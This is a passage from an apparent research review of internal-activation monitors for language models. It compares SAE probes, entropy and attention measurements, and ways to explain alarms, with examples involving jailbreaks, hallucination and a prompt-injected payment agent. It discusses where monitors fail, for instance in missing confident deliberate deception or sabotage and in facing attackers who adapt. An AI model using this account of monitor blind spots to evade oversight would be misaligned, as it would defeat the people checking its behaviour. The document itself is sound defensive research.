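| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The AUROC of 0.477 is poor evidence that SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B contain nothing useful, especially since Kantamneni and colleagues found a few tasks on which SAE probes for the same model beat the baselines. The score is below chance, and reversing the probe's scores would raise it to 0.523. The probe may have failed completely, with noise moving the AUROC slightly below 0.5. It is also possible that the learned pattern is reversed in the test data, or that the SAE does not fit the model's activations in this setting.

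The score of 1.000 for the largest model is a perfect ranking to three decimal places, which leaves no room for improvement. The benchmark may be too easy to distinguish between good monitors, perhaps because the two classes use different words. The two Gemma models give the most credible comparison, and there the SAE probes trailed by 0.21 and 0.24.

When Rahman concatenated the two sets of features, the classifier reached between 88% and 106% of the raw probe's performance, depending on the model. If these percentages are ratios of AUROCs, the largest gain was about 0.05 and the largest loss was 0.10 to 0.12. In that case, the largest gain must have come from Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, because 106% of the raw probe's AUROC on either of the other two models would be more than 1.

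The loss probably comes from overfitting, since the classifier still had all the activations. Separate penalties or stacking might have prevented it. Rahman's solution is to use the raw probe for detection and SAE features only to explain its alarms (see the section on explanations).

Stacking has not clearly helped in related tests either. Tillman and Mossing tried "prompted probing", which adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trains a probe on the activations that follow the question. They then applied SAEs to these activations and tested the combination on harassment. The best version roughly matched a max-pooled SAE probe without the question.

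In another experiment, Tillman and Mossing stacked the prompted probe's score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, which is a named feature. The stack did about as well as the better of the two signals. Both signals came from the same model processing the same prompt, so their errors probably overlapped. Tillman and Mossing also do not mention using out-of-fold scores, and without these the model that combined the signals may have relied too heavily on the probe.

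### What the dictionary leaves out

Rahman attributes the poor detection to how SAEs learn. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations with as little squared error as possible, using only a few features at a time. It therefore reduces error most by capturing directions along which the activations vary a lot. Dropping a direction with little variation adds almost no error, even if that direction separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

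Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE can have an excellent reconstruction score and still miss much of the variance outside one dominant direction. This happens because many language models produce a few extremely large activation values, which can put almost all the variance along that direction, the first principal component. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

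If SAE features leave out useful information, adding some of the dense activations back should help. One of Delisle and Tan's experiments comes close to testing this. They removed the dominant direction from the activations of eight models, trained SAEs on the remainder, and chose the 20 most informative features for each of four tasks on sentiment, news topics and emotions. They then gave the classifier one more input, the activations' position along the dominant direction. The table shows the average accuracy over the four tasks.

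| Model | 20 SAE features | 20 SAE features and the dominant direction | 100 SAE features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 74.2% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 79.7% | 79.8% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 79.3% | 79.5% | 83.4% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 79.4% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.3% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 86.2% |
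| Gemma-2-2B | 80.8% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.1% | 80.3% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

The extra input never changed average accuracy by more than about 0.2 points. This is weak evidence about dense activations in general, because the dominant direction contains little information relevant to these tasks. A classifier that used only this direction was 38 to 40% accurate, close to guessing, and removing the direction from the full activations made almost no difference.

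A probe on all the activations was 4 to 7 points more accurate than the 20 features, so the other activations contained information that those features lacked. With 100 SAE features, the gap was still about 1 to 3.5 points, and it was largest on the bigger models. A more useful experiment would stack the 20 features with the probe's out-of-fold score. This might recover the missing accuracy, but the gain would come through a side channel, the probe's score.

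## Adding hand-designed measurements of the model's internals

Hand-designed measurements, unlike SAE features, are based on a researcher's theory about what a failure looks like inside the model. Researchers have tested them mainly on jailbreaks and on hallucinations, which are answers that are false or unsupported by the source text. Most of these experiments compare the measurements with each other or use them in place of dense activations, so the results are only indirect evidence about hybrid monitors.

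### Why a formula can help a probe

Like an SAE feature, a measurement computed from an activation vector adds no information beyond what the vector contains. It can still help a linear probe, because many useful measurements are nonlinear functions of the vector, which the probe can't compute itself.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, and its activations are the two logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. With logits of (4, 0) or (0, 4), the model gives one token a probability of 98%, and the entropy is 0.13 bits. With logits of (2, 2), both tokens are equally likely, and the entropy is 1 bit. But (2, 2) lies halfway between the other two vectors, so a linear probe always gives it the average of their scores and can't rank it highest, whatever weights it uses. Adding the entropy as another input lets the probe rank the uncertain case highest.

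A hand-designed measurement can also summarise every layer or the attention weights, whereas a typical probe uses the activations of only one layer.

### Entropy at every layer

Each layer of a language model updates a token's vector in two steps. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If **x**_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, **a**_ℓ the attention block's output and **m**_ℓ the feed-forward block's output, then

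**x**_ℓ = **x**_(ℓ−1) + **a**_ℓ + **m**_ℓ.

At every layer, *TriLens* applies the logit lens to **a**_ℓ, **m**_ℓ and **x**_ℓ separately, using the model's final normalisation and output matrix. It then computes the entropy of each resulting distribution.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so this produces 96 numbers, while a single activation vector has 4,096. A small neural network then uses the 96 numbers to predict whether an answer is a hallucination.

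The researchers tested this on three models and four question-answering datasets. Each dataset had about 10,000 examples, half of them hallucinations. They started with the residual stream's entropies, then added the others. The table shows the average AUROC over the four datasets, with a classifier trained on hidden states (dense activations) for comparison.

| Model | Hidden-state classifier | Residual stream entropy | Residual stream and attention | Residual stream and feed-forward | All three entropies |
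|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.791 | 0.874 | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.768 | 0.847 | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.743 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.915 |

Adding either the attention or the feed-forward entropies to the residual stream's entropies helped in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Using all three sets added another 0.004 to 0.017 over the better pair. The larger number of inputs doesn't explain these gains, because a linear classifier gained almost nothing when the researchers repeated the residual stream's entropies three times.

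The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. For the same three entropies and kind of network, *TriLens* reports an average AUROC of 0.909 in its main results and 0.869 in a control experiment. That difference is about as large as the gain from adding the two extra sets of entropies.

The researchers never combined the entropies with the dense activations. The hidden-state classifier had a higher AUROC than the entropies in only one of the 12 combinations, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA (0.830 against 0.810). However, it used only selected layers, while the entropies covered the whole depth of the model, which may explain part of their lead. A fair test of a hybrid would train a probe on activations from several layers and then add the entropies.

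### Attention on the source text

When a model summarises a document, low attention on the document may be a sign that the model is making something up. Lookback Lens, a detector that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures this for each attention head as the model writes each token:

1. Average the head's attention weights over the tokens of the source text, giving C.
2. Average its weights over the tokens the model has already written, giving N.
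3. Compute the share C / (C + N).

If a head puts 60% of its weight on a source of 600 tokens and 40% on the 100 tokens written so far, C is 0.001 and N is 0.004, so the share is 0.2. Averaging keeps a long source from getting a high share just because it is long. The shares from all the heads then go into a logistic regression.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) combines these shares with 33 features that need no access to the model that wrote the answer. Twenty describe the text, such as whether a word also occurs in the source. Seven come from a language model that judges whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence. The other six measure how unlikely each word is according to TinyLlama, a small open model. A recurrent network processes the features forwards and backwards through the answer and scores every word.

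Itkin tested the detector on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. To compute the attention shares, Itkin ran the text through Qwen3-14B, which had not written the answers. On answers from open models, the results were:

| Features | AUROC per word |
|---|---|
| 33 external features | 0.819 |
| Attention shares | 0.838 |
| Both | 0.866 |

This is one of the clearest gains from adding a hand-designed internal measurement to observable features. The two kinds of features probably overlap, although Itkin describes them as capturing "orthogonal aspects of hallucination". If their scores were normal and independent, the formula for combining two scores would give an AUROC of about 0.91. The published results correspond to a correlation of about 0.47 between the two scores.

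The choice of classifier mattered more than the extra features. With the original logistic regression, the attention shares had an AUROC of about 0.73, so switching to the recurrent network raised AUROC almost four times as much as adding the 33 external features did. The recurrent network can use the fact that hallucinated words come in runs. In RAGTruth, a word that follows a hallucinated word is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a word that follows a correct one. Operators can expect lower scores when flagging whole answers. On the full benchmark, the 33 features had an AUROC of 0.840 per word and 0.795 per answer.

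TinyLlama's entropy was nearly useless alone, with an AUROC of 0.551. Itkin attributes this to the fact that a different model wrote the answer. Attention shares from a different model still worked, perhaps because they depend more on how the answer relates to the source than on the original model's uncertainty.

### The trend of entropy across a prompt

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tried to detect jailbreaks from how entropy changes from token to token. They applied the logit lens to every token of a prompt at one layer, computed the entropy at each token, and measured whether it tended to rise or fall over the prompt.

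Suppose the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. Kendall's τ is the share of all pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. Here entropy rises in one of the ten pairs and falls in nine, so τ is −0.8. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring positions that go in a chosen direction. Three of the four steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.75. An average can miss a trend, since the reversed sequence has the same average entropy but a τ of +0.8.

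The researchers compared three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of ordinary ones. At a layer about 69% of the way through each model, monotonicity separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.759 on Gemma-7B. Harmful prompts had a falling trend on Llama and Qwen but a rising one on Gemma, so they had to set the direction separately for each model. The researchers chose this layer because it performed best on average, which probably inflates the results slightly.

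When the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, monotonicity's average AUROC fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. The lowest AUROC was 0.09, on Llama, which means that the measure usually rated a harmless prompt as more dangerous than a harmful one. Monotonicity evidently reflected the style or structure of the prompts. Prompt length may also play a part, because it affects entropy and the researchers did not compare their measure with a length-based detector.

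Nikolenko and colleagues scored each measure alone and left combining them with hidden-state probes to future work. AlignTree, a jailbreak detector presented at the AAAI conference, is closer to a hybrid monitor. It feeds two scores into a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. One score measures how far the activations lie along the "refusal direction", which is associated with the model's refusals, and the other comes from a nonlinear classifier. Only the refusal score has a meaning a reviewer could name.

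Pairing the refusal direction with the nonlinear classifier makes sense because, as Nikolenko and colleagues note, adversarial prompts can suppress the refusal direction, and the classifier might still detect those prompts. A decision tree can also set the threshold for one score based on the value of the other, which a weighted sum can't do.

### Testing the measurements in another language

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether measurements still work when the language or the dataset changes. It used six models and three sets of questions: TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. GPT-4o labelled the models' answers, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 91% of 180 sampled answers.

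The detector used three groups of features:

- Hidden-state features measure how much the activations change between layers. They consist of the cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance between the vectors of every second layer, averaged over the answer.
- Attention features apply the same two measures to the attention weights.
- Probability features summarise the highest and lowest next-token probabilities at each step, for example by their quartiles.

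All three are hand-designed, so "hidden-state" here doesn't mean dense activations. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models and over every pairing of training and test data in each column.

| Features | Same dataset | New dataset, both Arabic | New language, same questions | New language and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state | 0.684 | 0.647 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| Attention | 0.620 | 0.585 | 0.611 | 0.581 |
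| Probability | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.578 | 0.542 |
| Attention and probability | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.637 | 0.595 |
| All three | 0.715 | 0.687 | 0.605 | 0.619 |

Hidden-state features were the best single group on familiar data, and attention features were best when the language changed. Adding attention and probability features to the hidden-state ones raised the AUROC by about 0.03 on the same dataset, 0.04 on a new dataset, 0.05 in a new language, and 0.06 when both changed. The added features therefore helped more when the test data differed more from the training data.

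But the results behind these averages varied widely by dataset and model. On English TruthfulQA, attention and hidden-state features tied at 0.69, so the lead of the hidden-state features came entirely from the two Arabic datasets. Across languages, much of the reversal came from one model, Silma, which its developers optimised for Arabic. Its hidden-state features had AUROCs of only 0.32 and 0.43, while its attention features reached 0.71 and 0.64. Without Silma, the two groups were almost equal across languages (0.59 and 0.60), and using all three groups was again better than using only attention and probability (0.64 versus 0.62).

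HalluScore is also an imprecise test. The published F1 scores imply that Phi-4-mini answered only about 9 of the 206 test questions correctly, so ranking one or two answers differently could noticeably change the AUROC. The reported variation between runs comes from retraining the detector and doesn't include this uncertainty.

The cross-language tests were also somewhat easier for the detector than deployment would be, because Alansari and colleagues rescaled the training and test features separately so that both had the same distribution. An operator would need a batch of answers in the new language to do this, though the answers wouldn't need labels.

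### Choosing from too many detectors

Miyazato and colleagues, whose comparison of stacking and concatenation came up earlier, also tested whether combining two internal sources works better than using one. They combined detectors trained on the outputs of attention heads with detectors trained on whole layers. Both kinds use dense activations, so the experiment doesn't directly test named features, but it shows how a useful signal can get lost when sources are combined.

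On the MMMU-Pro benchmark, stacking only the layer detectors was 0.006 to 0.024 better than stacking the mixture for all three models. On CRAG-MM, the mixture was better by 0.010 for one model and 0.001 for another, and worse by 0.011 for the third.

The method of choosing detectors may explain the losses. Pixtral-12B has 40 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives 1,280 attention detectors and 40 layer detectors. Miyazato and colleagues ranked them on half of a small validation set, kept the best 30 attention detectors and the best 10 layer detectors, and then used the other half to add detectors one at a time. On MMMU-Pro, each half had fewer than 90 cases. With 30 candidates compared to 10, the attention detectors had more chances to score well by luck.

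The results for Pixtral on MMMU-Pro fit this explanation. The mixture's AUROC equals the attention-only AUROC for all four ways of combining detectors, which suggests that the search selected no layer detectors. Yet the layer detectors alone reached 0.826, compared with 0.802 for the mixture. If a researcher adds a few measurements to a large set of probes, a search could leave them out in the same way. The researcher can prevent this by reserving a place for each kind of signal.

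### When a measurement adds something

These results suggest that an extra measurement helps mainly when the test data differ from the training data or when it captures something the existing inputs miss. The evidence for the first condition comes mostly from *CrossHallu*, where the gains grew as the test data moved further from the training data. *TriLens* adds indirect support. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, the average AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.848 for the entropies and from 0.778 to 0.678 for the hidden-state classifier.

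Entropy trends are a clear exception, since their ranking reversed when the harmless prompts changed. A simple formula, like a probe, can depend on an accident of the training data. Measurements are therefore worth testing as protection against unfamiliar data, but an operator can't assume they will work.

Changes in the data can't explain the gains that *TriLens* and Itkin's experiment found within a single dataset. The second condition fits those gains better, because the entropy of the residual stream doesn't show how certain the attention and feed-forward outputs are separately, and the 33 external features contain no attention weights.

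However, new information doesn't always improve detection. *TriLens* also measured how much each layer's predicted distribution differs from the final layer's, which can't be calculated from the entropies. This measure detected hallucinations fairly well on its own, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, but adding it to the entropies changed the average AUROC by less than 0.001. Measuring how much the attention and feed-forward distributions disagree added only 0.001 on average. Both measures probably detected the same hallucinations as the entropies. So even with a plausible theory for why a measurement would help, researchers still need to test whether it improves detection when added to the existing features.

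### From hallucination to deliberate misbehaviour

The hallucination detectors rely heavily on uncertainty, but a model that deceives its user or sabotages a task may show little of it. Confident errors already cause trouble in the hallucination tests, where Alansari and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B often gave its tokens high probabilities even when it hallucinated. A detector that relies on token probabilities could miss a deliberate lie for the same reason.

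The false answers in the training data may also differ from deliberate falsehoods. *TriLens* ran each model over finished answers, and for two of the four datasets it used labels that came with the data. The models had not necessarily written the false answers, so high entropy may partly reflect text that the model was unlikely to write. That part of the signal may be missing when an agent sabotages a task, because the agent writes its own text and chooses its own actions.

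Attention on the source text could even be misleading. In the bill example, an agent that copies the attacker's account number from the file may attend closely to the source, so a detector trained on hallucinations would classify the payment as well supported. The focus score described earlier suits this case better, but it was unreliable on AgentDojo.

The advantage of Itkin's recurrent network may not carry over to agents either. Hallucinated words tend to follow one another, but an agent can do all its damage in a single tool call, such as a money transfer.

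Finally, an attacker, unlike a hallucinating model, may try to avoid detection. Nikolenko and colleagues did not test prompts written to hide the entropy trend, and they labelled prompts by their source without checking whether the model complied. To find out whether such a measurement can help protect an agent, researchers would need to label what the agent does, add the measurement to a probe, and let attackers adapt to the combined monitor.

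## What the named features explain

An operator may want named features even when they don't improve detection, because a reviewer can read them as reasons for an alarm. The operator can include the named features in the score together with the activations and show the reviewer how much each feature contributed, or use only a probe on the activations to raise alarms and list the named features afterward. Either way, the explanation can show why the alarm went off, but not why the agent obeyed an injection.

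### Why the weights can mislead

When named features enter the score, we can write it as

z = g(**c**) + r(**h**),

where **c** is the vector of named features and **h** the vector of activations. The function g is something a person can read, usually a weighted sum, and r is the sidechannel. The score z is in log-odds.

In the bill example, let c be 1 if the tool result contains an order addressed to the assistant and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the best monitor adds 3 to the log-odds when c is 1. The agent's model has read the same tool result, so its activations probably encode the order too, and r can reproduce c from them. The monitor can then reach 3 in many ways:

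| Weight on c in g | Amount r adds when c = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 5 | 3 |

These monitors all give the same score to any given case, so they detect equally well. But a reviewer who reads the weights would conclude from the top row that the order raised the risk, from the middle row that it made no difference, and from the bottom row that it lowered the risk.

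Statisticians call such weights unidentified, because different values fit the data equally well. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2021) describes the problem for models that add a neural network to an ordinary regression. If the two parts share an input, any linear effect of that input can move from the regression to the network without changing any prediction. A penalty on large weights selects one split, but as with concatenation, that split can understate a named feature's effect.

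The problem also occurs in trained models. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, trained a linear classifier to judge from photographs whether a celebrity is young. Its inputs were named attributes, such as grey hair, and unnamed sidechannel values. When the classifier was trained for accuracy alone, many of its largest weights were on the unnamed values. Other models relied on their sidechannels even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the named concepts contained all the information they needed.

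### Fitting the named features first

The most direct remedy is to train g before r exists. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with image classifiers. For a monitor, the steps would be:

1. Train g on the named features alone, for example by logistic regression.
2. Freeze its weights.
3. For every training case, add r's output to g's log-odds, and train only r's weights to reduce the cross-entropy of the sum.
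4. Show the reviewer both contributions with every alarm.

As with stacking, it is safer to use out-of-fold log-odds from g in step 3. Otherwise r will learn to correct too little.

The named features in the original experiments were visual concepts such as stripes, or a bluish-white veil over a skin lesion. For each concept, the researchers took 50 pairs of images with and without it and trained a linear classifier to separate their embeddings. They then used the direction the classifier found to measure the concept in new images. Here, g was a sparse weighted sum of these measurements, and r was a linear model on the full embedding.

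| Task | Named concepts | Original network | g alone | g and r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects (accuracy) | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB, bird species (accuracy) | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (AUROC) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (AUROC) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Because this procedure prevents r from changing the weights in g afterwards, those weights describe how the named features alone predict the outcome. An operator can also measure how much the unnamed part, r, contributes by dropping it. On HAM10000, eight concepts account for nearly all of the performance. On CIFAR-100, dropping r lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the 170 concepts with 527 taken from text descriptions, g alone reached 0.600 and the hybrid 0.691, so the loss shrank to 9 points. An operator whose monitor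 relies heavily on r could likewise look for features still missing from g.

Freezing g keeps its weights fixed, but r can still reverse its prediction. Suppose the named features give a payment log-odds of −1, a risk of 27%, and r adds 4. The total is 3, a risk of 95%, so the alarm goes off even though the named features counted against it. A reviewer who saw only the named contributions would be misled. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked their classifiers, r mostly changed predictions that g had got wrong and left confident ones unchanged. But they warn that r may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and they tested only images.

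### Taking the named features out of the activations

Rügamer and colleagues train both parts together but first remove from r's inputs everything that the named features can predict linearly. For a monitor, this means regressing each activation entry on the named features over the training cases and keeping only what the regression leaves over. If C is the table of named features, with one row per case, and H the table of activations, the new activations are

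H̃ = (I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ) H.

A toy case shows the effect. Let the outcome be Y = 2x + noise, where x is a named feature. There are two activation entries, u1 = x + v and u2 = x − v, where v has nothing to do with x or Y. The average of u1 and u2 is exactly x, so a model of the form

Y = w·x + a·u1 + b·u2

can represent the true relationship with the weights (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) or (3, −½, −½), among others. The projection subtracts x from both entries and leaves v and −v. No combination of these can imitate x, so the weight on x has to be 2, apart from the error that comes from the noise.

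Rügamer and colleagues prove that the projection leaves only one possible linear part. Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) describe *deepregression*, a package for the statistics language R that inserts the projection automatically when a network shares inputs with the readable part of the model.

A weight can be unique without being a causal effect. Suppose that only the urgency of an injection affects whether the agent obeys, and that urgent injections tend to be longer, so that urgency = 0.5 × length + an unrelated remainder. If length is a named feature and urgency isn't, the projection leaves r only the remainder. Length then receives a weight equal to half of urgency's true effect, although length itself has no effect. Fitting g first gives the same result. With either method, a positive weight means that cases with more of the feature tend to be riskier, but it doesn't show that the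 feature causes the risk.

The guarantee also covers only linear effects. Lee and Kondor's "policy mismatch", in which a model helps with a risky request or refuses a harmless one, is an "exclusive or" because it occurs when exactly one of two features, risk and refusal, is present. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature predicts a mismatch by itself, so the best weighted sum gives both a weight of zero. Debot and Marra use the same pattern to show that a model can end up relying entirely on a sidechannel even when the named features determine the answer. The projection doesn't prevent this, because the product of two features isn't a linear function of them. The designer can fix this by adding the product to g as another named feature.

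In *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, Rügamer (2023) lists the drawbacks of projecting during training. Neural networks usually train on small batches of cases, and the software has to compute a new projection for each batch. Training then converges more slowly, and the prediction for one case depends on which other cases share its batch. If there are more named features than cases in the batch, r becomes zero.

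A monitor that uses stored activations can avoid the batch problems, because the researcher can run the regression once on the whole training set and apply the same coefficients to every new case. But the number of features is still limited, because with 1,000 SAE features and 400 labelled cases, the named features can usually reproduce every activation entry on the training cases, which leaves nothing for r to learn from.

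Rügamer's own solution is to train the two parts without restriction and then move the overlap from r to g. The researcher regresses r's output on the named features, adds the resulting coefficients to the weights in g, and subtracts the fitted values from r's output. In the toy case, if unrestricted training ends with the weights (0, 1, 1), r's output is 2x. The regression gives a coefficient of 2, so the weight on x in g rises from 0 to 2 and r's output falls to zero.

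This changes no scores, so it can't harm detection. It is also the remedy that takes the least work for an existing monitor. Since r produces one number per case, the researcher needs only one regression with 30 inputs, whether the monitor uses concatenation or stacking. The result depends on the cases in that regression, though. If the relationship between named features and activations changes after deployment, r will again contain some of the named features' effect, and the operator will have to repeat the calculation.

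### How often the sidechannel decides

Even when the weights in g are trustworthy, most of a monitor's alarms may come from r. Debot and Marra propose the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) to measure this. The researcher runs the model twice on every case, once normally and once with the sidechannel's output replaced by a value that doesn't depend on the case, such as the sidechannel's average output. The score is the share of cases in which both runs lead to the same decision.

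Because alarms are rare, a monitor can get a high score even when most of its alarms depend on the sidechannel. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms on 10,000 tool results. With the sidechannel off, it raises 20 of those alarms and 20 new ones. The decision changes for 100 results, so the SIS is 99%, but 80% of the original alarms depended on the sidechannel. Operators should therefore also report the share of alarms that remain when the sidechannel is off.

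Estimating that share reliably takes a reasonable number of alarms. The inequality that Debot and Marra use for confidence intervals gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points for 100 alarms and about 4.3 points for 1,000. (The worked example in their paper has a margin of 2 points, which is too narrow.)

To reduce reliance on the sidechannel, Debot and Marra added a training penalty on the difference between predictions with and without it. In the model that judged whether celebrities were young, the large weights then moved to named attributes, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. On the digit task, models that fed the named digits into a neural network could be accurate without the sidechannel, but most models with simpler, more readable rules had to give up either accuracy or independence from it. A designer whose g is a plain weighted sum might therefore try products of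 features, or a small decision tree, before adding the penalty. Both datasets consist of images, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers for an AI monitor.

Researchers can also test whether the named features matter at all. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) replace the named features of one case with those of another, randomly chosen case and leave the sidechannel unchanged. If the named features are useful and the sidechannel doesn't duplicate them, performance should drop. If performance barely changes, the named features have little influence on the decision. Swapping the sidechannel instead shows how much the model depends on the unnamed part. Both swaps use values from real cases, which avoids testing the model on values it would never receive.

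Reviewers may want to correct a named feature. Suppose the monitor has marked a tool result as containing an order to the assistant, but the reviewer sees that the order comes from an email between two colleagues and sets the feature to 0. The contribution from g falls, but r may still contain the same mistaken evidence. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modelling the named and unnamed variables with a joint normal distribution, so that correcting one also updates the others. If a concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with an unnamed variable, lowering the concept by 3 lowers the unnamed variable by 1.8. The paper reports better predictions than competing models on image tasks with incomplete concepts, and corrections still worked. If a monitor has already projected the named features out of r,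 their covariance with r is zero, so no such update is needed for linear dependence.

### A language model with named parts

Researchers can also build the split into the monitored model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to pass its computation through a layer of concepts just before it chooses a token. The researchers extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained a second model to label more than a trillion tokens of text with those concepts. An unnamed part of the layer carries whatever the concepts leave out. The score of each possible next token is the exact sum of the contributions from the concepts and the unnamed part.

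The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Larger versions routed more of their predictions through the named concepts. A monitor for such a model could use these concepts as ready-made features, along with the exact amount each one contributed to a token.

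Even with an exact sum, researchers have to drop the unnamed part and test what is left to find out how well the named part would do alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with their CIFAR-100 classifier, which lost 16 points. The concepts also describe how the model produced its next token, so a monitor would still need labelled cases to learn which concepts predict unsafe behaviour.

### Explaining an alarm after it goes off

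If a probe on the activations alone decides which prompts to flag, named features can't harm detection, and the monitor needs to compute them only for flagged prompts. Rahman proposed this design after SAEGuardBench and called it InterpGuard. A linear probe scores each prompt and reaches an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training. For flagged prompts, the system runs the SAE, picks the ten most active features, and looks up their labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features. For 98% of the harmful prompts, the ten features included safety concepts.

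How much a reviewer can learn from this depends on how often the same thing happens with safe prompts, and Rahman's project page gives no rate for those. With ten features, at least one safety-related label could often appear by chance. If 10% of all features had such a label, ten features picked at random would include at least one 65% of the time.

The right comparison group is the probe's false alarms, since those are the only safe prompts a reviewer sees. Many of them are probably harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which would naturally activate safety concepts. The table assumes that half of the flagged prompts are harmful and that the 98% also holds for those:

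| False alarms with a safety concept in the top ten | Chance the prompt is harmful if a safety concept is listed | Chance if none is listed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 2% |
| 50% | 66% | 4% |
| 90% | 52% | 17% |

In the bottom row, the list of concepts hardly changes the odds, but it may well make the reviewer more confident.

The listed features may also have had nothing to do with the alarm. InterpGuard picks them by how active they are, while the alarm depends on the probe's weights. If the SAE's features have values *f*ᵢ and directions **d**ᵢ, and the error **e** is the part of the activations that the SAE misses, a linear probe with weights **w** has the score

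z = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (**w**·**d**ᵢ) + **w**·**e** + constant.

Each feature's contribution is its value times **w**·**d**ᵢ, so ranking features by contribution can give a very different order from ranking them by value. Suppose a feature for instructions to an assistant has a value of 8 and adds 0.05 per unit, while a feature for account numbers has a value of 3 and adds 0.6 per unit. The instruction feature is more active but contributes 0.4, and the account feature contributes 1.8. If the error term contributes another 2.5, more than half of the score behind the alarm doesn't come from any named feature.

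The error term could be large. Rahman examined how activations vary in a safety-related subspace. One direction accounted for 13% of the variance in what the SAE reproduced and 58% of the variance in what it missed. A probe that relies on such a direction would get much of its score from the error term, and SAE features could not explain that part of the score.

With a linear probe, listing features by contribution and reporting the error term takes almost no computation. Removing a feature's part from the activations lowers the probe's score by exactly the calculated amount. For a nonlinear probe, the operator has to remove the feature and compute the score again. As a control, the operator should also remove other features that are about equally active. If the score falls just as much, the test gives no reason to single out the listed feature as the explanation.

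Even a correct account of the probe's score doesn't show what led the agent to act. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe reveals only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. Likewise, an SAE feature can help reproduce the activations without being a unit of the model's computation.

### Checking the labels

All of these explanations depend on the names being right. This is doubtful for SAE features, since Kantamneni and colleagues' feature for living rooms failed on French translations.

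Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so two versions of a Serbian sentence can differ only in their alphabet.

Karne used Gemma-3-27B and labels that a language model had written for Neuronpedia. For each sentence, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase and whose labels described a subject, such as "Olympic athletes". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it wasn't:

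| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. They missed Serbian sentences in Cyrillic a third more often than the same sentences in Latin letters. Karne attributes both gaps to the model being trained on far less Serbian than English, and on less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin letters.

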